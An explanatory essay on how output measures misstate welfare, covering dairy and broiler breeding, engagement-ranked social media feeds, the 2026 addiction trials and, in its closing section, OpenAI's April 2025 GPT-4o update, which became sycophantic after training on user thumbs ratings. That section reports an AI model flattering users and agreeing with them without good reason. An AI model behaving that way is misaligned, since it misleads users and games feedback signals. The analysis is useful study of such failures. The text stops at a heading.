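Here a is the welfare gained with each extra kilogram of yield that comes from better care, and b is the welfare lost with each extra kilogram that comes from breeding. Suppose a is four points per 1,000 kg and b is five. All the figures below are invented.

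| Year and farm | Milk per cow per year | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, poorer care | 5,000 kg | 50 |
| 1970, better care | 6,000 kg | 54 |
| 2000, poorer care | 8,000 kg | 35 |
| 2000, better care | 9,000 kg | 39 |

Anyone who visits both farms in the same year will find that the cows giving more milk are better off. Anyone who follows either farm for 30 years will find that its cows give 3,000 kg more milk and are worse off by 15 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If care and breeding vary independently across farms, the relationship between yield and welfare in any one year depends on

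a × variance of C − b × variance of G

Farms that buy semen from the same few bulls have genetically similar cows, so most of the difference in milk yield between them comes from care, and higher yield is likely to go with better welfare. Where farms differ in both genetics and care, as in France, the effects of the two on this relationship can cancel out.

The model also explains why producers sincerely believe that contented cows milk well. They see a cow's yield drop when she falls ill and recover when she does. They don't see how the same cow would have fared with her great-grandmother's genes. Determining whether b is positive, meaning that breeding for milk harms cows, requires evidence from genetics.

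### What breeding for milk did to cows

Dairy breeders record the milk production of a bull's daughters and other relatives, use these records to estimate what he will pass on, and breed the best bulls to many cows by artificial insemination. They repeat this each generation. Until the mid-1990s, breeders in most countries selected mainly for milk yield, fat and protein, and physical features such as udder shape. Disease changed a bull's ranking only if it affected one of these traits.

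*The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* (Oltenacu and Broom, 2010) reviews the results of breeding dairy cows for yield. Average annual milk yield per cow in the United States rose by 5,997 kg between 1957 and 2007, and genetics accounted for 3,390 kg of that increase. Exports of American Holstein semen grew from about 400,000 units in 1973 to almost eight million in 1997, which spread the same kind of cow across much of Europe. In Sweden, annual yield per cow rose from 4,200 kg in 1957 to 9,000 kg in 2003.

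Fertility fell over the same period. In the United Kingdom, 56% of cows became pregnant at the first insemination in 1975–1982, compared with about 40% in 1995–1998. In 143 American herds, cows needed about two inseminations per pregnancy in 1980 and more than three and a half in 2000. British estimates of lameness rose from under 10% of cows per lactation in 1980 to over 20% in 1990.

Trends like these are weak evidence against breeding, partly because other things changed during the same years. More farmers moved their cows into cubicle houses, which Oltenacu and Broom name as one cause of the increase in lameness. Geneticists can better separate the effects of breeding from those of other changes by comparing related animals. If daughters of bulls with high genetic merit for milk get mastitis more often than daughters of other bulls, some of the same genes probably affect both milk yield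 and mastitis.

The usual measure is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when the genetic influences on two traits are unrelated, and positive when genes that raise one tend to raise the other. A review of 14 genetic studies found these correlations with milk yield:

| Health problem | Genetic correlation with milk yield |
|---|---|
| Ketosis (a disorder caused by a shortage of energy) | 0.26 to 0.65 |
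| Mastitis | 0.15 to 0.68 |
| Lameness | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Ovarian cysts | 0.23 to 0.42 |

Every range lies above zero, so breeding for milk alone should make all four problems more common. Quantitative genetics gives a simple rule for how much:

change in health trait = genetic correlation × change in yield

One set of Scandinavian estimates put the average genetic correlation between yield and mastitis at 0.43. Changes in each trait can be measured in genetic standard deviations, a unit based on how much animals differ in their genes for that trait. If breeders raised yield by two of these units, the genetic tendency to mastitis would rise by 0.86 units, even though they had not selected for it.

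Frondelius and colleagues are more cautious, writing that there is still no clear evidence that rising yield causes worse health. Their caution is reasonable for the historical trends, since feeding and housing intensified at the same time. It is less persuasive against the genetic correlations, which have the same sign across several diseases and many studies. The case for treating poor fertility as a welfare problem is weaker. Oltenacu and Broom argue that a cow that cannot reproduce is failing to cope with her surroundings, but failing to become pregnant need not make her suffer. The stronger reason for concern is that infertility often results from uterine disease or exhaustion, which she may well feel.

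The damage can't be seen in milk records, even though illness reduces milk. Frondelius and colleagues cite a review in which lameness reduced milk yield by 270 to 574 kg per lactation and high-yielding cows were more likely to become lame. A cow with the genes to give 9,000 kg who loses 500 kg to lameness still gives far more than a sound cow of the 1950s. The lost milk gives the farmer a reason to treat her, but a breeder who looks only at milk still has a reason to breed from her father.

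### Where the energy for extra milk comes from

Rolf Beilharz and colleagues proposed resource allocation theory to explain why high output and poor health go together. An animal has limited energy and nutrients for growth, movement, fertility, fighting infection and everything else its body does. If breeders select for more of one output, the animal has less for the rest. Better feed can raise the limit, but further selection uses up the extra. In a 1998 review, Rauw and colleagues wrote that in highly productive animals "less resources will be left to respond adequately to other demands".

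A dairy cow comes closest to this limit in early lactation. Her milk production rises faster than her appetite, so for roughly the first third of lactation she puts more energy into milk than she takes in from food. She makes up the difference from body fat. If the gap is large enough, she begins to break down muscle, which Oltenacu and Broom describe as a sign of starvation.

Breeding for yield widens the gap between the energy cows need and the energy they eat, because their appetite increases less than their milk production. The genetic correlation between yield and feed intake is between 0.46 and 0.65, and high-yielding cows do not seem to digest their food much more efficiently. They also need more time to eat, which leaves less time for lying down. Compassion in World Farming's *EFSA dairy report*, a campaign group's digest of advice from the European Food Safety Authority, links a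 long or severe energy shortage to reduced fertility and to digestive, metabolic and infectious disease. It adds that some farmers use hormones to treat the fertility problems. Like the antibiotics that worried Ruth Harrison, these treatments can maintain output without removing the cause of the problems.

The theory predicts that harm will be greatest where resources are scarce. Consistent with this, two studies found that milk yield had stronger unfavourable correlations with udder health and conception in poorer environments. The theory also implies that excellent feeding and care can protect high-yielding cows to some extent, which fits the Finnish results. But cows that need such care to stay healthy are at greater risk when they get only ordinary care.

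### Breeding for health as well as milk

With a genetic correlation of 0.43, many bulls still have daughters that give a lot of milk and resist mastitis. Breeders can find these bulls by ranking them on an index, a weighted sum of several traits, instead of on milk alone. Nordic breeders had included health and fertility in their indexes for about 20 years when Oltenacu and Broom reviewed the results.

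In Norway, cases of treated mastitis rose from 0.15 per cow per year in 1975 to 0.44 in 1994, then fell to 0.23 by 2002, after breeders had begun to select for resistance. Because only treated cases were counted, part of the fall could be due to a change in when farmers call the vet. In Sweden, Holsteins lost fertility about half as fast as other Holstein populations. This difference is easier to attribute to breeding because the cows compared are of the same breed, though Swedish farms may also feed and manage their cows differently.

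A Danish calculation shows the price of a broader objective. It projected ten years of selection under two indexes.

| Index | Change in milk per cow | Change in mastitis treatments per 100 cows |
|---|---|---|
| Milk only | +1,179 kg | +12.9 |
| Mastitis resistance at double the weight of milk | +964 kg | −5.5 |

Farmers using the broader index would get 215 kg less milk per cow, about 18% of the projected gain, and have 18.4 fewer treatments per 100 cows. A British calculation suggested that breeding for mastitis resistance and fertility as well as milk could bring an economic return up to 80% higher than breeding for milk alone. Both results are projections rather than farm records, but they suggest that breeders did not have to choose between cows' health and farmers' income.

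Breeders in other parts of Europe and in North America began adding health and fertility to their indexes in the mid-1990s, though Oltenacu and Broom called their first steps timid. One obstacle was that genes affect disease resistance less than they affect milk yield, so breeders need records from many daughters to judge a bull, and Nordic programmes used more than 120 per bull. Another obstacle was that many Nordic bulls had foreign fathers with no health records.

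A health measure can also fail as an objective. Breeders often select against mastitis by choosing bulls whose daughters have few white blood cells in their milk, because the count rises during an infection. Some researchers worry that continued selection for low counts could produce cows that are slower to send white blood cells to an infected udder. If they are right, breeders would be weakening the cow's defence while improving a sign of health. Oltenacu and Broom say the question needs more research.

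### Growth and lameness in meat chickens

Breeders select broilers mainly for fast growth. Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, report that growth increased by over 400% between 1957 and 2005. Modern fast-growing breeds can gain more than 60 grams a day and reach slaughter weight in less than six weeks.

Researchers assess how breeding for yield affects meat chickens' legs with a gait score, usually from 0 to 5. A bird that scores 0 walks smoothly. At 2 it has a definite abnormality that does not affect its ability to move, and at 3 it limps or staggers and will not run. A bird that scores 5 cannot walk without using its wings or crawling on its shanks. Researchers think birds that score 3 or more are in pain. In older surveys, between about 28% and 57% of commercial meat chickens scored this high, though breeders have selected against leg disorders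 since then.

Dixon (2020), in *Slow and steady wins the race*, compared three widely used fast-growing breeds with one slower-growing breed, the Hubbard JA757, keeping 400 birds of each breed in similar pens on the same feed. Dixon assessed them at the same weight rather than the same age. The fast-growing birds reached 2.2 kg at about 35 days and the slower-growing birds at 48. Between 27% and 39% of the fast-growing birds were obviously lame, compared with 10% of the slower-growing birds. The slower-growing birds also spent more time active and less time sitting.

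The slower-growing birds were sounder, and the design rules out lower weight and better housing as the reason. Surveys that compare organic with conventional farms have trouble ruling out housing. But the breeds differed in more than growth rate. One fast-growing breed, like the slower one, had low mortality and few birds culled for lameness, so breeders seem able to reduce some leg problems without slowing growth.

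Experiments that slow the growth of a single breed provide the best evidence that fast growth itself harms chickens. When researchers fed one fast-growing breed less, so that it gained 48 grams a day instead of 66, the birds walked better. In a comparison of 13 breeds, birds that took 54 days to reach 2.7 kg walked worse than birds that took 81 days. Riber and Wurtz conclude that fast growth, especially early in life, puts more stress on a skeleton that is still developing. They also found more heart disease, skin damage and deaths among faster-growing birds.

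Inactivity can also make broiler production look better. Producers want low feed conversion, the kilograms of feed a bird eats for each kilogram it gains. Walking, scratching and exploring use energy that could have become meat. Dixon notes that an improvement in behaviour, such as more activity, may therefore increase feed intake or delay slaughter. A bird that sits still because its legs hurt saves that energy, although severe lameness can also keep it from reaching food. Early slaughter also helps to hide leg problems. In one study, a fast-growing breed's walking deteriorated rapidly from six weeks of age, and most farmers have sent the birds to slaughter by about then.

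Slower-growing breeds reduce these problems, but they eat more feed to reach the same weight and produce less breast meat. Dixon found that their meat was of better quality, though, and farmers can often charge more for it. Small changes in growth may matter too. In Denmark, organic producers switched to a different breed and the permitted growth rate rose from 35 to 38 grams a day. A 2022 survey found that their birds walked worse than those surveyed five years earlier. Riber and Wurtz mention the change of breed and growth limit as a possible cause, but walking also worsened in conventional flocks, so something else may have contributed.

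### Parent birds that stay healthy because they are hungry

Farmers slaughter broilers before they are old enough to breed, so separate flocks produce the chicks. These parents, called broiler breeders, have much the same genes for rapid growth and the appetite that goes with it. But they have to live for more than 60 weeks and stay fertile, which they could not do well if they ate as much as they wanted. So until the birds mature at about 20 weeks, farmers ration their food to as little as a third of what they would otherwise eat.

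Researchers call the result the broiler breeder paradox. Rationed birds are physically healthy and reproduce well, but they are chronically hungry, which shows in abnormal behaviour and signs of frustration. Birds that could eat freely would not go hungry, but they would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile. As long as breeders select for fast growth, farmers can reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

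This case is harder for those who defend output as a measure of welfare than the case of lame cows or broilers, because adding a health check would not reveal the problem. A flock of hungry parent birds could do well on fertility, weight and survival, partly because they are hungry. An assessor would have to watch how the birds behave, or test how hard they will work for food, as Dawkins did with laying hens. Welfare Quality's hunger criterion for cattle would not be enough, because it relies on finding very lean animals and a rationed bird may not be thin.

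Changing the ration does not solve the problem of hunger in breeding hens, but changing the breed might reduce it. Dixon notes that the mothers of slower-growing broilers are themselves slower-growing or dwarf hens, which can eat more without growing too fast and still produce well.

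## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies choose posts by how much engagement each is likely to produce, much as dairy breeders chose bulls by their daughters' milk. The companies make this choice whenever someone opens the app, rather than once a generation. Unlike with cows, researchers can ask people whether they wanted the posts they saw, and can pay them to stay off social media for a month to find out how they feel.

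### How one weight changes what comes first

The order of a feed depends on the weights the company gives to the user's predicted actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten actions, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Stanford University (2026) describes a "For You" algorithm that gives special weight to replies.

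In the invented example below, users can only like or reply. A like always counts 1, and the company is deciding whether a reply should count 4 or 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 4 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Angry post about an election | 5% | 4% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Guide to mending a bicycle | 12% | 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

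For the same user and posts, the photo ranks first with a reply weight of 4, and the angry post ranks first with a weight of 10. The order changes when the weight passes 5, because the angry post is 3 percentage points more likely to get a reply and 15 points less likely to get a like. The formula also gives furious and grateful replies the same weight, unless the company predicts them separately.

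The bicycle guide ranks last either way. It may be the post this user would value most, but someone who reads it and then goes to fix a bicycle leaves no like or reply. Ziv Epstein, who led the research that Stanford University describes, says platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Fox gave the same explanation in 1981 for animal scientists' reliance on growth and yield.

### What Twitter's ranking chose, and what users wanted

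Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed a tweet came from.

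The chronological feed is a good comparison because it already reflects whom the user chose to follow. If someone follows only angry people, both feeds will be full of angry posts. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
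| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

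Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less of the other three emotions, since platforms test rankings for their ability to bring people back. Anger was the dominant emotion among political tweets, with a difference of 0.75 in what writers expressed and 0.37 in what readers felt.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants wanted its tweets only very slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less. A company that judged the feed by time spent would have recorded a clear success and missed that participants preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

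Removing unpleasant posts can also reduce engagement, which gives a company a reason to keep them. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced the toxic content people saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and people saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect, but a ranking trained on engagement would still shift toward showing more toxic content.

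Platforms could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 available. The resulting feed was less partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

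Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may reasonably prefer such a feed, but it could leave them more confident in what they already believe. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility partly fixed this problem. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

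The simulation could reorder only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. The audit, which Milli and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, is still unusually direct evidence of a gap between engagement and what users say they want. It isn't direct evidence about wellbeing, since a tweet can make someone angry for a minute without making their life worse. Andrew Guess and others found that Facebook's and Instagram's rankings had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

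### Facebook's comments and YouTube's surveys

In January 2018, five years before the Twitter audit, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site's feed would start to favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. He expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

Facebook measured meaningful interactions by assigning points to each type. A like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, according to leaked internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021. This scoring had the same weakness as the invented example, because people comment at length on posts that annoy them. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to reach people. One Polish party's social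 media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but does not address the party's explanation for why its posts changed.

Facebook was willing to accept less time spent on the platform, so the change was substantive. But it replaced one engagement metric with another. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions", counted actions such as comments, and its name reflected Facebook's hope that those actions were meaningful.

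YouTube moved further from pure engagement. In 2012 it began to favour watch time over clicks, because people who click on a misleading title usually stop watching soon after. It later asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would give. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, described the method publicly in 2021.

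These surveys can reveal that someone regretted a video they watched to the end, which would count as a success if measured by watch time. But they measure what people think of a video rather than how those people are doing. Someone could give five stars to every video they watched between midnight and three in the morning and still feel terrible the next day.

### Paying people to stay away

Taking a feed away from some users at random tests more directly whether it benefits them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. Their subjective wellbeing rose, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. They also became less politically polarised and knew less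 about the news. On an objective list theory, which treats knowledge as good in itself, this loss of knowledge counts against leaving, even though a mood questionnaire would not measure it.

Two of the same economists then helped lead a far larger experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to do so for only the first week. Some authors worked at Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

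Participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the team's threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the study's many other outcomes.

*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the question of whether this effect is large or small. It is small for one person. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about four people in 100 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard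 deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had 15%.

People who left Facebook gave up about 37 minutes a day on it and felt slightly better. If those minutes had been doing them good on balance, losing them should have made people feel worse, so the result doesn't support using minutes as a measure of benefit. Defenders of social media are right that effects this small also don't support the claim that these apps ruin the typical adult's mood.

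The average may also hide a larger effect on some users. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect on every other group was less than half as large and could have been zero. The team had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed significance (P = 0.062), so the finding needs replication. It does match a concern that people raised before the experiment.

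Phone records from about a quarter of participants show that people who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, and those who left Facebook spent only about nine minutes a day less. They spent the rest of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. The experiment therefore compares Instagram mainly with other apps, several of which also rank by engagement, and may be weak evidence of what would happen if people left such feeds altogether. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were adults.

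Meta ran its own test with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the results, which lawyers for US school districts found in the company's documents. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then ended the research, although a staff researcher defended its conclusions. Meta's spokesman said the method was flawed. He may be right, and outsiders could not check because the documents were not public, but the result is consistent with the two published experiments.

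### The price of leaving alone

Economists often value a free product by asking people how much money they would want for giving it up. Since the product costs nothing, they count the whole amount as consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay. This is the most careful way to infer benefit from use, because the estimate comes from people weighing the product against money instead of from clicks.

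By this measure, social media looks very good for people. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, TikTok users wanted $55 on average to leave the platform for four weeks, and Instagram users wanted $47 (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026). About 90% of users put a positive value on access. The students had reason to answer honestly because some would later get a real offer at a random price, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it.

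The researchers then changed who else would leave.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average answer of TikTok users | Average answer of Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| The student, with other participants on campus also asked to leave | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| The student and every other participant on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

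The students wanted money to leave on their own, but on average they would pay to have everyone leave together. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist.

These answers are consistent with rational choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student's wellbeing would be 10 if nobody had TikTok, 4 if everyone else used it and the student did not, and 7 if the student used it too. Once everyone else is on TikTok, the student joins and would want compensation worth 3 to quit while the others stayed. The student would also give up 3 for nobody to have TikTok. Logins, minutes and consumer surplus all reflect the student's gain from 4 to 7 by joining, but not the drop from 10 to 7 that comes from everyone using TikTok.

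The reasons students gave fit this explanation. Among those who kept using a platform they wished everyone could leave, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The researchers also asked about a maps app, which a student could stop using without missing much socially. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without it.

The evidence of a trap is weaker than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its existence, so the negative average depends on some students disliking it strongly. For TikTok, 60% of users gave answers that implied they would pay to be rid of it on campus, but only 33% said outright that they would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two kinds of answer are closely correlated across individuals, but that doesn't explain the gap between the totals.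 College students may also depend more than older adults on what people around them use.

Even so, consumer surplus measures benefit only if people who don't use a product are no worse off because it exists, and the experiment undermines that assumption. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the effect on students' welfare is positive by the standard measure but negative once the harm to people who stay off the platforms is included.

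The 2018 Facebook experiment gave another reason to doubt these valuations. After four weeks off Facebook, people valued it less than they otherwise would have, so Allcott and colleagues suggested that the usual figures overstate its benefit. People may have found they missed it less than they expected, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, the price people name is partly a result of using Facebook every day.

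Part of the defence still holds. When a student asks for $55 to quit TikTok while their peers stay on it, that is good evidence that quitting alone would make the student worse off, but poor evidence that the student is better off because TikTok exists. A parent or regulator who cuts off only one teenager may well make that teenager lonelier.

### What the 2026 trials revealed about metrics

In early 2026, executives had to defend engagement under oath at a trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products to be addictive, and that using them had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

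Zuckerberg testified that Instagram had once set goals for time spent but had moved away from them in favour of usefulness. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports his assumption that people use a valuable product more because it helps them. This is plausible for most valuable products, but it doesn't justify inferring value from use. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, raised this problem by asking whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg said he was not sure how to answer and did not think the question applied.

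The documents suggest that time spent remained important at Instagram after the company stopped setting goals for it. According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, most of the documents that focused on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that jurors also saw "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the plaintiff's account of these benchmarks and said that time spent was one of the few ways to compare Instagram with its competitors. Even if the milestones were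 forecasts rather than targets, a manager whose performance review mentions time spent has a reason to increase it.

Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, reports that in 2013 YouTube set itself the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Goodrow, who had described the star ratings in 2021, defended the goal as a measure of value to viewers. In The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), he also says that endless scrolling would count as a failure, because YouTube wants people to find what they want quickly. This distinction is sensible, and Bing's engineers drew the same one when they stopped treating extra searches as a sign of success. But total watch time doesn't reflect it, since an hour that someone meant to spend and an hour that they regret add the same amount.

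The defence also cited time spent on the site, with YouTube's lawyer telling jurors that the plaintiff had averaged only 29 minutes a day (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*). An average over years can include months of very heavy use, and it does not prove that someone was unharmed if it is low, or that they benefited if it is high.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Damages in Los Angeles were $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, puts the New Mexico judgments at more than $900 million.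 Meta is challenging the outcome in both states.

The Los Angeles verdict concerns one young woman, whose problems Meta's lawyers blamed on her troubled home life, so it cannot settle how feeds affect people in general. The deactivation experiments don't contradict the verdict, because an average change of 0.04 or 0.06 standard deviations among adults is compatible with serious harm to a few people who started using social media as children.

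A third case, brought by state attorneys general in federal court in Oakland, ended in a settlement on 26 August, eight days after the trial began. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and continued to deny wrongdoing. Rossini points out that the settlement also stopped more evidence from coming out, including evidence about Meta's research on young users. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed the agreement the same day, though Rossini described it as awaiting approval two days later.

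The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. Meta must limit their use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also hide like counts and offer a feed without personalised ranking. The terms don't specify an objective for the personalised feed during the two hours, so Meta could still rank it by predicted engagement.

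A default limit for nearly every teenager has an advantage over one set by a single family, because a teenager misses less when friends are offline too. The college students' answers suggest that this matters, since they wanted less money to leave when others might leave with them. But teenagers can switch apps, as the adults who left Instagram did. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and making matching payments, and Meta (2026) argues that the measures will be truly effective only if they do. Meta would also lose fewer users to these rivals if they did, but phone records from its own experiment support the argument.

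## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Social media companies mostly infer what users like from clicks and time spent, but ChatGPT users can also rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started withdrawing the new version because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them without good reason.

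In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May described the training and the tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added accounts that more than 40 current and former employees gave the *New York Times*, some of them anonymously.

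### How the thumbs entered training

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding it was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

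An invented example shows how this can happen even when each change looks harmless. Suppose the primary signal and the new signals each score a reply from 0 to 1, and the new signals have a share w of the total weight:

total = (1 − w) × primary score + w × new score

| Reply to a weak business plan | Primary score | New score | Total if w = 0.25 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
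| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If a team tests one new signal with a quarter of the weight, the candid reply still scores higher. Adding a second signal of the same size that also favours flattery doubles w to 0.5, which is above the 0.4 threshold, so the flattering reply then scores higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and its early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have tipped the balance towards flattery when combined. The example illustrates this mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect was, because OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights and not all the changes were reward signals.

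### What OpenAI knew before the release

Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small number of users. According to four employees, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed tracking of use in early 2023, when some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, how many users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

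Before release, HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong the conversation and gave excessive praise.

| Evidence before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
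| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Favourable |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Unjustified agreement and praise | Not part of the release process |

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI's mistake would be worse if it overruled a specific warning about sycophancy than if it overruled a vague unease.

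OpenAI says it had to decide whether a few subjective judgements by testers were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results, and it chose to trust the users who had liked the model. The testers had no measurements to compare with the A/B test results. The company's rules also treated some safety failures, but not a bad personality, as reasons to block a release.

The favourable evidence was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the A/B test will record higher ratings. Such a test can confirm that the training worked without showing that the new model is better for anyone. Return visits were somewhat separate evidence, since OpenAI did not name them among the reward signals, but people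 may return for flattery as well as for help.

OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy before releasing it. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test would probably have flagged this update, although it would not have shown how users were doing, because it examines only the model's replies.

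### The complaints and the rollback

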